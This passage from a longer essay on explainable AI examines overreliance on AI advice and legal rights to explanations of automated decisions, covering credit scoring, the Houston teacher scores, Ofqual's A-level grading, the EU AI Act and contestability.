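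The sign-of-competence theory better explains why people follow wrong advice more often. The theories are compatible, and a loan officer could easily be subject to all three effects. A chart makes the score look professional, the officer has no time to study it, and even if the officer did, it would not show whether the applicant will repay. An experiment that varied these three factors separately could establish which matters most, but none of the experiments above did so.

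### Making people decide or think first

If people defer because they never form their own opinion, designers could ask for one before showing the advice. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, people priced all the apartments before they learned about the model. Those who saw its formula were then as good at correcting the bathroom mistake as those who did not. The researchers did not assign people at random to decide first or later, so another difference between the experiments could explain the result. But it fits the dermatology experiment, in which people deferred more when they saw the advice first.

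Deciding first also makes people resist good advice. In the puzzle experiment with 27 people, those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82 per cent of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36 per cent of the time when they were most confident. Sticking with a confident answer is useful only if confident people are usually right.

In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways to make people think, which researchers call cognitive forcing. People had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or click to request it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest.

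*Justified or Just Convincing?* lists cognitive forcing among the interventions that reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance, because people do not get better at telling right advice from wrong. Forcing may also leave many errors in place. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such designs in AI-assisted writing and found that people were generally worse at judging drafts with planted errors than drafts without them.

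Forcing loan officers to write down a decision before they see the score makes most sense for the lender where a wrong decision is expensive. An officer who has to do this for each of 300 scores will probably start to type anything that makes the score appear, but might take the request seriously if it came up for ten large loans a day.

### Showing how uncertain the system is

An AI system's confidence can be more useful than its reasons. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the AI got eight of 50 beer reviews wrong, and seven of these were among the 25 it was least confident about. Someone who copied the AI on the other 25 would get 24 right. If they judged the uncertain ones themselves, with the 82 per cent accuracy of people working alone, they would get another 20.5 right, making 89 per cent overall. People who were shown the AI's confidence achieved this same accuracy, so an explanation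 could add little unless it helped with the uncertain reviews.

Cohen and colleagues tested a similar rule on the puzzles. It used the AI's answer when the most probable option was well ahead of the second, and the person's answer otherwise. This would have made 69.5 per cent of answers correct, compared with 60.5 per cent for people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so it still needs its own trial.

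On the LSAT, people who saw ChatGPT-5's probabilities were 47.0 per cent accurate, about the same as people who saw only its answer, because it often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. A team therefore has to check on past cases that a system's confidence matches its accuracy before showing confidence figures to anyone. Clinicians who used Jabbour and colleagues' biased model would have gained little from such a figure if the model reported the same confidence for healthy lungs in an 80-year-old as for diseased ones.

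### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

Tim Miller, whose review of everyday explanations influenced the field, proposed a more radical change in 2023. The user would name a hypothesis, and the system would supply evidence for and against it instead of recommending an answer. A loan officer who thinks an applicant will repay might see that the applicant's debt is low for their income, but also that most past borrowers with a recent missed payment and a similar income had trouble repaying.

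Miller's proposal removes the advice that people defer to and gives them something to check. Bansal and colleagues tested only part of this idea, because their AI still recommended an answer while highlighting the words that supported each of two possible answers. In their pilot study, highlighting words for both answers made people less likely to accept wrong recommendations, but also less accurate when the AI was right. The main study found no significant difference in overall accuracy between explaining one answer and explaining two.

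*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment in which people gave their opinion on each aspect of a decision, then discussed with the AI system any points where they and the system disagreed. They relied on the system more appropriately than people who received conventional explanations.

Miller's approach depends on the user having a good hypothesis. A doctor who never thinks of a rare lymphoma will not ask for evidence about it. The approach may also reduce accuracy in routine work, where people often do worse than the model. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study, participants would have priced ordinary apartments better if they had copied the model's prediction. The approach therefore suits decisions in which the user knows things the system does not, such as why an applicant missed a payment.

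### Should medicine rely on validation instead?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that doctors should not depend on current explanation methods to judge whether a particular output is right. Doctors who see a heat map tend to assume that the model used the same feature in the marked region that they would have looked for. The researchers recommended thorough validation, which means testing a model's accuracy on patients whose data was not used to train it, including patients from other hospitals. People already accept many drugs based on trials, without fully understanding how the drugs work.

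Jabbour and colleagues' results support the negative half of this argument. Validation could also have exposed their biased model, but only if the testers had checked its accuracy in the right groups. For example, a test could include 1,000 patients, 100 of them aged 80 or over. If the model is right about 95 per cent of the younger patients and diagnoses pneumonia in all the older ones, of whom 40 have it, it is right in 855 + 40 = 895 cases. Its overall accuracy of 89.5 per cent looks respectable, but it is wrong about 60 per cent of the older patients.

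*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a problem that validation can miss even when testers compare groups. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care relied on, among other things, whether a priest had visited the patient. These visits do predict death, so including them improves the model's accuracy on past patients from the same hospital. If the hospital later offers every patient a visit, the predictions may become wrong. A test at another hospital would reveal this weakness only if priests' visits followed a different pattern there. An explanation that lists the model's most important inputs can reveal it immediately.

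That is a good reason for developers and auditors to examine explanations before a model is used on patients, but a weaker reason to show them to a doctor who is treating one patient and has little time to investigate the model. Developers can miss such a clue too, as most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study missed the spike at age 38, so someone needs to be explicitly assigned to look for inputs that make no medical sense.

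A hospital that shows explanations to its doctors has to validate the explanations as well. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Jabbour and colleagues called for careful tests of how AI fits into clinical work. Their own experiment could serve as a model.

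## What must people be told when an AI system decides about them?

People affected by an AI system's decision can usually rely only on what the organisation discloses, whereas a doctor who doubts a heat map can examine the patient again. Organisations have often disclosed information that suited a different audience.

### A phone contract for ten euros

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency, had found her creditworthiness insufficient. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case.

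The customer relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian court had already ruled against Dun & Bradstreet, which had neither supplied this information nor adequately explained why it couldn't.

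A score suited the phone operator, which only had to accept or refuse the customer. She needed to know which facts the agency had used, because any of them could have been out of date or about another person. She also needed to know how someone with a good score could be refused.

CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, reports that the administrative court in Vienna wanted her to receive at least the data, the mathematical formula behind the score and the specific values in her case. An expert could have recalculated the score from these, but a customer without an expert might still not have understood it.

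### Teachers who could not check their scores

The Houston school district in Texas judged its teachers partly by "value-added" scores, and teachers could lose their jobs over a low score. The software company SAS calculated the scores by comparing the progress of each teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the average. Teachers received their scores and some general information about the method. That would have been enough for a parent who wanted the basic idea, or for an official comparing schools.

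A teacher facing dismissal needed to find out whether the score was correct. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, so nobody outside the company could recalculate the score. The district acknowledged that correcting a mistake in one teacher's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court applied the constitutional rule that public employees must be told the reasons for their dismissal in enough detail to let them show any error. The judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores and allowed this claim to go to trial. The judge also thought that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but that the district might then have to stop basing dismissals on the scores. The two sides settled before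 trial, with the district agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

The teachers needed their pupils' data and someone independent who could repeat the calculation. A clearer explanation would not have solved their problem. A bar chart of SHAP values for each teacher would have come from the same calculation as the score, so an error in a pupil's record would have affected both.

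### Students and a 319-page report

In 2020, the British government cancelled A-levels, the school-leaving exams that decide who gets into most English universities, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, asked teachers to propose a grade for each student and rank the students in each subject. A statistical model then predicted how many students at a school would get each grade, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years and the earlier attainment of its students. In larger classes, the model assigned these grades using the teachers' rankings and did not use the grades the teachers had proposed.

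If the model predicts two As for a class of 20, the student ranked third gets a B, even if the teacher proposed an A and the class is the best the school has ever had. Almost 40 per cent of the A-level grades students received in August were lower than their teachers had proposed.

On results day, Ofqual published a 319-page technical report. It worked well for its real audience of statisticians and journalists, who quickly drew attention to one of the grading rules. In classes of five or fewer, students received their teachers' grades, which tended to be higher. This favoured private schools, where small classes are more common.

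A student with an unexpected B needed a much shorter explanation, such as "Your teachers ranked you third of 20. From your school's past results, the model allowed two As in your class." The student would then have known that the grade depended on a ranking and a quota, and so what there was to dispute. But students had to appeal through their school and could not challenge the ranking, so even a perfect explanation would have left most of them with little they could do. Four days after results day, the government and Ofqual reversed the policy and gave each student the higher of the calculated grade and their teachers' grade.

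### What the EU court required

The CJEU ruled in the Austrian case on 27 February 2025 that the organisation responsible for an automated decision must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The description must show the person which of their data the organisation used and how, so that they can understand the decision and challenge it.

The CJEU requires the explanation to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", as quoted in Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Sending people the algorithm does not meet this standard, because it is not concise or intelligible enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* notes that a detailed description of every step of the calculation does not meet it either. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led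 to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, though the court did not make it compulsory.

The earlier letter to the loan applicant would probably come close to meeting this requirement, but it leaves out how the lender used the facts it lists. One more sentence would help: "Income raises your score, debt and missed payments lower it, and one missed payment counts as much as €5,000 of income." The words "actually applied" also rule out plausible but unfaithful explanations, such as the letter that gave a change of address as the reason.

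The Houston teachers' main complaint was that they could not see the formula, while the CJEU held that a formula is not enough. The two courts' rulings are compatible, because someone who wants to challenge a score may first need a short account to decide whether hiring an expert is worthwhile, and then the formula so that the expert can verify the result.

Dun & Bradstreet, like SAS, had trade secrets to protect. The CJEU held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal its trade secrets, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This gives the technical detail to people who can evaluate it, but the person affected then depends on how thoroughly they examine it.

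The ruling also covers scores that one company calculates and another uses. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 judgment about the German agency SCHUFA, a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have replied that it had only supplied a number, and the phone operator could have replied that it knew nothing about the calculation. Twelve days after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the Austrian data-protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to make its members aware of the right to information about credit scoring.

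### Who may ask, and for what

The GDPR is one of several laws that a refused applicant might invoke:

| Law | Who has the right | What they can find out | Required form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Anyone subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles applied to their data | Concise, transparent, intelligible, easily accessible |
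| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer whose creditworthiness a lender assesses with automated processing of personal data | How the lender assessed them, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | Clear and comprehensible |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful |
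| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | An applicant refused credit | The principal reasons | Specific |

The word "solely" limits the GDPR right. If the lender's clerk seriously examines each case and often overrules the score, the decision may not be solely automated, and the applicant may have no claim under this article. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 closes this gap for loans because its rights apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing. It also lets consumers give their view and ask the lender to review the decision. EU member states have had to apply their national versions of the directive since 20 November 2026.

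The directive would not necessarily have helped the Austrian customer, because an ordinary phone contract is not a loan. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is broader and covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, the evaluation of workers and the assessment of students. If a European school authority used an AI system to grade students or to decide which teachers to dismiss, the affected students or teachers could ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. People request this explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than from the company that built it.

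Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026), Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore applies to credit scoring instead. A lender that bases its refusal letters on Article 86 could be following the wrong law.

The starting date of Article 86 is less clear than it should be. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI". FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the requirements for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves its wording unchanged. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces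 the provision on dates, which does not list Article 86 among the postponed parts.

On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has therefore existed since 2 August 2026. But the rules the EU postponed include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. Until then, a person who wants an explanation can more safely rely on the GDPR or, for a loan, the directive.

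### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

European applicants generally have to ask for these explanations, but American lenders must notify refused applicants without being asked. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to do so, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of their right to request them, which protects people who would not have thought to ask.

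Under Regulation B, a lender may not give failure to reach the required score as the only reason for a decision, so "You scored 35 and needed 40" would be insufficient. The official commentary says that the reasons must be the factors the lender actually used, and that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "debt" can be enough, even though it does not tell the applicant what to aim for.

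The commentary also accepts more than one way of picking the main reasons from a scoring system. The lender may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. In the loan example, the average applicant had an income of 35, a debt of 4 and no missed payment. Suppose that people who only just passed had an average income of 30, a debt of 4 and 0.8 missed payments, which gives exactly 40 points. The refused applicant, with an income of 30, a debt of 5 and one missed payment, would then get one of two sets of reasons:

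| | Points compared with all applicants | Points compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | 0 |
| Debt | −3 | −3 |
| Missed payment | −10 | −2 |
| Total | −23 | −5 |

One letter would give income and the missed payment as the main reasons, and the other would put debt first. Both are faithful, and the law appears to allow either. The second comparison is more relevant to an applicant who hopes to qualify next time, because it adds up to the five points they were short.

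In 2022 and 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published circulars on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. It stated that a lender cannot give vague or missing reasons on the grounds that its model is too complicated to explain, and cannot just tick the nearest item on the standard form if that item does not reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew the circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The act and the regulation still require specific and accurate reasons, but applicants can no longer cite the bureau's view of how that requirement applies to opaque models.

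Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, would have extended the duty beyond credit to decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and insurance. Companies would have had to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision and the AI system's part in it. The law's requirements were also the most tailored to the audience. Companies would have had to write the statement in plain language, provide it in every language in which they ordinarily do business, and make it accessible to people with disabilities. In 2026, legislators replaced the law with SB 26-189, which imposes lighter duties, centred on notices to people who receive an adverse decision.

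### How far the audience shapes the form

Words such as "intelligible", "comprehensible" and "meaningful" make sense only in relation to a reader, so European law makes the form of an explanation depend on its audience, though it does not go as far as people-centred design. Sovrano and colleagues point out that a legal explanation need not be fully personalised. It can address the "average" customer or patient, and it can be in the official language even if the recipient reads another one better.

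None of the provisions in the table requires an organisation to test its explanation on anyone. A lender could have its lawyers approve a letter as intelligible without showing it to any applicants. If a court later had to decide whether the letter met the standard, the lawyers' opinion would help the lender's defence less than a design team's test showing that most applicants could name the inputs and say what would have changed the result.

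### Which methods would satisfy the AI Act?

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods best fit the Act's requirements. They read Article 86 as requiring an explanation of a single case that is faithful, robust and brief, and rated ten methods on aspects of these qualities from 1 to 5. "Robust" here means that the explanation stays much the same when irrelevant details change, and that nobody can easily manipulate it. A formula then converts the ratings into scores between 0 and 1. The following scores come from applying that formula to their ratings:

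| Method | Faithful | Robust | Brief | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (rules for a single case) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (a set of rules guided by SHAP values) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scored highest for the information that suppliers must give deployers (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76). Sovrano and colleagues stress that a high score does not prove legal compliance. They had ChatGPT draft the ratings, then changed all of them after checking the literature. The ranking of the methods stayed the same when they varied the weight of each legal requirement by up to 0.2.

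The order is more sensitive to the ratings themselves. DiCE got the lowest possible rating for stability because it searches for counterfactuals from random starting points, so two runs can give different answers. With a stability rating of 4 instead of 1, it would score 0.80 and tie with SHAP. For a simple model such as the loan formula, the lender can calculate the counterfactuals exactly, which removes the instability, so the low rating describes DiCE more than counterfactual explanations in general.

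The scores also don't measure whether the recipient can use the explanation. Sovrano and colleagues deliberately rated only the methods that extract information from a model, and treated presenting that information as a separate task. That division is reasonable for engineers, but it means a lender cannot read the ranking as advice to send applicants a SHAP chart. SHAP values do not contain the counterfactual information that the CJEU suggested.

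### Stating the limits of an explanation

Even a correct counterfactual can mislead people if they infer too much from it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old who is refused a loan and learns that an account balance of $14,000 instead of $4,000 would have been enough. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. With some models, being two years older could lead to another refusal, and she could not tell this from the explanation.

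Günther and colleagues therefore want organisations to supply an "explanation card" stating how far the reader can rely on the explanation. To write one, the organisation has to examine how the model behaves around the applicant's case and around the suggested change, then describe the result in plain sentences. They built a card for a decision tree trained on German credit data from the time of the Deutschmark. The card advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put at least 100 marks in it. It adds that the advice holds only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a change in the applicant's job or number of dependants could alter the result.

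Few applicants would have guessed that opening a checking account could get their loan application rejected. A card for the loan formula would be less surprising: "A debt of €3,330 or less will be enough as long as your income does not fall below €30,000 and you miss no further payments." This wording is better than "with the other figures unchanged" because it shows the applicant which changes are harmless.

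A card can also show that an explanation is worthless. If the advice holds only within a tiny range around the suggested figures, hardly anyone could follow it successfully, and the lender should look for another explanation or another model. Günther and colleagues argue that this moves the responsibility for avoiding misunderstandings from the reader to the organisation that provides the explanation.

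Their legal argument rests on Article 13 of the AI Act, which will require the supplier of a high-risk system to give the deployer the information it needs to interpret the output. A lender that bought its scoring software could receive cards from the supplier and turn them into letters to applicants. The two readers need different cards, however. The example card for doctors, which accompanies SHAP values, shows a chart with error bounds for each input, and Günther and colleagues concede that it is more technical. They have not yet tested either card on users, so it is unclear whether applicants would read the caveats or stop after the first sentence.

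### An explanation or a justification?

Górski doubts that any account of how a model works can give applicants what the law promises them. An applicant might learn that an age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a refusal. This figure describes the calculation, but the applicant still can't tell whether the lender was allowed to count age this way. Górski fears a "regulatory fiction" in which lenders satisfy the letter of the law with figures that are useless to applicants. Górski therefore argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification of the decision.

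The Consumer Credit Directive sets a standard for such a justification. Lenders must base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. The lender in the example could fairly easily defend its use of debt, but it would have more trouble defending a model that used information about an applicant's friends on social media, even if the letter clearly explained how they affected the score.

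A justification can't replace a faithful explanation, though. A lender's lawyer could convincingly defend a refusal by citing the applicant's debt when the model had relied on their postcode. Górski avoids this danger by asking for both the justification and the technical explanation, so that a reader can check whether the lender is defending the decision it actually made.

*An Uninterpretable Right* makes the more fundamental objection that rights to explanation are reassuring but ultimately misleading, because legal and machine reasoning do not match. The objection is strongest for an opaque model with thousands of inputs, where nobody may be able to state the "main elements" of a decision in terms that a court would recognise as reasons. It is much weaker for a score with three inputs. The Houston and A-level cases lie in between, since people had designed both calculations and could describe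 their principles. The teachers and students lacked access to their own data and a way to have mistakes corrected, and a law can require an organisation to provide both.

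## Can an explanation help someone challenge a decision?

To challenge a decision, a person needs to know which data the organisation used, whether those data are correct, whether the rule it applied is justified, and who has the power to review the result. Suppose the refused loan applicant never missed a payment, but a clerk entered someone else's missed payment in their file. Without that entry, the score would be 45, enough for the loan. A feature attribution gives the missed payment −10, so the applicant can see that the entry lowered the score. But it would give the same −10 if the applicant really had missed a payment, because the attribution describes how the model used the data and doesn't check whether they are true.

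The applicant knows every payment went through, but can't use that knowledge without seeing the record. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should show applicants the data it holds, ask them to confirm it, and rerun the application if any of it is wrong. An explanation might also reveal the error, but only by chance.

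Huang and Grote distinguish contestability, which concerns changing a past decision, from recourse, which concerns getting a better decision next time. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision as sound and wants advice, while someone contesting it suspects a mistake and has to find it, even though the organisation may prefer that nobody does. They set a fairly low standard of evidence for a challenge. Information supports one if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review even if not enough to overturn the decision.

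### What counterfactuals can contribute

Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactual explanations partly to help people challenge decisions. European data-protection law lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves. But in 2017, well before the EU court's judgment on credit scores, Wachter and colleagues read the law as not requiring organisations to disclose which records had most influenced a decision. Someone looking for a mistake might therefore have to check tens of thousands of entries. An applicant who is told "With no missed payment, you would have got the loan" knows to check the missed-payment entry first.

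A lender can tell a refused applicant what threshold, such as a minimum income, they would have had to meet to get the loan. It can find this by running the model on altered inputs, without publishing the formula or even understanding how the model works. If the lender also promises by contract to honour the stated thresholds for a certain time, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, an applicant who meets one and is still refused can hold the lender to that promise.

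However, a counterfactual about income would not lead anyone to the false entry. The letter to the refused applicant left out the counterfactual about the missed payment. That was sensible for an applicant who had missed a payment, but it removed the most useful sentence for an applicant who had not. (The letter did list the inputs, which would have revealed the error.)

According to Huang and Grote, this conflict is common. Advice for next time has to be about things people can change, while a challenge often concerns things they can't easily change, such as race, sex or age. A single counterfactual is unlikely to serve both purposes.

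### Who chooses the counterfactual?

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that somebody, usually on the organisation's side, has to choose among the many true counterfactuals. At best, a lender decides what is good for the applicant, and at worst it picks whatever suits its own interests. Even a well-meaning lender would have to intrude on the applicant's privacy to respect their wishes, because it would need to find out whether they could get a better job or were due a raise.

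The suggested change may also have side effects. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that considers both income and length of employment. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job reaches the recommended income but has no time in the new job, and may be refused again. An applicant who waits for a raise may need less extra income than recommended, because their length of employment grows in the meantime.

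Researchers have responded by restricting counterfactuals to changes people can make. The simplest restriction excludes impossible advice, such as becoming three years younger. Karimi and colleagues, whose 2021 work Huang and Grote summarise, look for the action that would lead to approval with the least effort, and use a causal model to predict how it affects the other inputs. The applicant who borrows €2,000 for a training course raises their debt to €7,000, so they need an income of €35,500, not €32,500, because 71 − 21 − 10 = 40. The lender can calculate this only if it knows that the applicant will pay for the course with borrowed money.

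Giving people more counterfactuals would leave the lender less room to choose, but Barocas and colleagues warn that it could eventually reveal the whole model. The loan formula would be revealed quickly. The two limits in the letter show that €1,667 less debt counts as much as €2,500 more income. If the lender adds that someone with a debt of €5,000 and no missed payment needs an income of €27,500, anyone who knows that the score is a weighted sum can work out exactly who gets a loan.

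Someone who suspects discrimination may need many more counterfactuals. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a candidate who would have got an interview as a white man, but not as a white woman or a man of another race. Checking race and sex separately would miss this. With three characteristics the organisation should not consider, there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

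Someone challenging a decision may need more than the right counterfactual. A lawsuit over Kyle Behm's job applications alleged that a hiring algorithm used irrelevant personality tests and screened out people with certain mental health conditions. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would have helped Behm, who had bipolar disorder, but he also had to show that his disorder had affected the result and did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to show that it did not affect his work. Another candidate with the same counterfactual but no such reports would have had a weaker case.

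### How the reference changes the main reason

Feature attributions give the explainer a similar choice, because every contribution depends on the reference applicant. The lender can describe the same score of 35 in any of these ways:

| Reference applicant | Income | Debt | Missed payment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants (score 58) | −10 | −3 | −10 | Income and missed payment |
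| Average approved applicant: income 40, debt 4, no missed payment (score 68) | −20 | −3 | −10 | Income |
| Same income, debt of 2, no missed payment (score 54) | 0 | −9 | −10 | Missed payment |
| Average applicant who only just passed (score 40) | 0 | −3 | −2 | Debt |

All four rows are correct. But if the missed payment is a clerical error and the letter gives only the main reason, an applicant compared with the average approved applicant will believe their income was too low and have no reason to suspect the false entry. With the last comparison, which seemed the most useful for an applicant hoping to qualify next time, they would focus on debt instead.

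Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the organisation and the person challenging its decision have opposed interests. The organisation wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest. Because there is no uniquely correct explanation, it can find one that is hard to dispute, even without trying to trick a particular explanation method.

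The same harm can happen without any bad intent. Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl use the term "explainability pitfalls" for the harmful effects of explanations when nobody meant to manipulate the user. A developer might choose the average approved applicant as the reference because it seems a natural target for someone who wants a loan, and the applicant would still overlook the clerical error. Looking for dishonest lenders would not prevent this. A rule that fixes the reference in advance and requires the letter to list every input would help against both careless and dishonest choices, at least for a model with three inputs. If a model has hundreds of inputs, the letter has to leave most of them out, and somebody still has to choose which ones to include.

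### What an explanation can prove

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with an opaque model, which refuses an applicant with a debt of €5,000. The explanation shows that the model would have approved the same applicant with a debt of €5,100. More debt should not help, so the model must be wrong in one of the two cases. But the mistake could be the approval at €5,100, and the lender can reply that the model should have refused the applicant in both cases.

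Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove that when an explanation from counterfactuals, LIME or anchors conflicts with a person's expectations of how a sensible model behaves, it shows at most that there is an error somewhere near their case. With LIME, the error may be only a slightly wrong probability that affects no decision. This also assumes that the person's expectations are right. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, even if someone expects two nearly identical applicants to get the same answer.

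Günther and colleagues identify a more general problem. They define an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model behaves in other cases. Before seeing the explanation, an applicant has a set of models that they think possible and that give their output. The explanation rules out the models that don't match it. It is uninformative if, for practically any finite sample of other cases, the remaining models can produce every pattern of outputs that the original set could. This happens when the possible models include very complex ones, because such a model can match the explanation by adjusting its behaviour in a tiny region and do anything elsewhere.

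The proofs cover data in tables and assume that the software calculates the explanations exactly. The results hold even if the lender is honest, and for several of the methods, receiving explanations of any finite number of cases does not help. However, a counterfactual is informative if the lender can guarantee that it is the nearest one, because every closer case must then get the same decision as the applicant. Lenders can rarely guarantee this in practice, because most software searches for a close counterfactual without ensuring that it is the closest. A rule is also informative if it has no exceptions.

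Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if it rules out some behaviour with certainty, a much stricter standard than Huang and Grote set for a challenge. An applicant refused by a model that approves people for having more debt has good reason to ask for a person to review the case, even without proof that the refusal was wrong. Post-hoc explanations can therefore help people start a challenge, though winning it will usually take other evidence.

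### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should persuade a lender to change its decision by its own standards, for instance because it wants to lend to everyone who will repay. They propose the following grounds:

- Wrong data. If the applicant proves that the payment went through and the model then gives a score of 45, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model.
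- Disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a computer starts from, and different choices can lead to different decisions about the same person.
- Overlooked evidence. A student accused of cheating can show early drafts and handwritten notes that the detection software did not consider.

To illustrate the second ground, suppose the lender trains 100 models that are equally accurate overall, and 60 of them refuse an applicant while 40 approve. If refusal is the right decision on the available data, 40 models are wrong, and if approval is right, 60 are. A model chosen at random therefore has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about this applicant, provided the data are correct and the lender has no good reason to prefer one of the models.

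Such a split shows that the decision is uncertain, but not that the refusal was wrong, so it is a stronger argument for human review than for automatic reversal. The lender could also influence the result by deciding which models count as equally good. Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to draw the models at random and without regard to the applicant's data, but somebody outside the lender would have to check that it did.

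Explanations can help people find overlooked evidence. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a model classifies as high-risk for chronic fatigue. A counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his diet, which is plausible because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply to him. He can learn from the counterfactual what to respond to, as long as he knows enough about iron and his own illness to see the problem.

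Both papers recommend letting people test their own changes on the model, but only a limited number of times, because unlimited queries could reveal the model or sensitive information. An applicant who suspects that the missed payment lowered their score could enter zero missed payments and see the score rise to 45. Since people may not know what to ask, Huang and Grote suggest that a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge could help them, much as a doctor asks about habits a patient would not think to mention. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and that already privileged people may be better able to use what they learn to manipulate the system.

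### Causes and justifications

Some applicants accept that the lender's data are correct but doubt that the lender should be allowed to use them. Górski argues that the right to explanation should include a legal justification, drawing on a distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone arrived at a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the reasons that support it (the context of justification). A judge may reach a verdict by intuition, for example, but an appeal deals with the written reasons. On this view, it matters less to the applicant that the lender deducted 10 points for a missed payment than whether it has a good reason to do so.

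Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, reach a similar conclusion from psychology. People tend to see a decision-making system as expressing the intentions, beliefs and values of the institution behind it. They therefore expect more than a description of how the system produced the result, just as they would if an employee had refused them.

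A justification can hide the real cause of a decision, and Behm needed both for his complaint. It depended on the algorithm having used his personality test, but he also had to argue that employers should not use such a test for that kind of job.

One document need not meet both demands. Huang and Grote hold that justification concerns the whole model, and that the developers and the organisation have to provide it because an ordinary applicant cannot test whether a model is reliable. The lender could publish one justification for everyone, including its evidence that people who have missed a payment default more often, and send each applicant the data and calculation for their own case. An applicant who disputed the decision would then know whether they were disputing the general rule or its application to them.

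### Do explanations discourage people from appealing?

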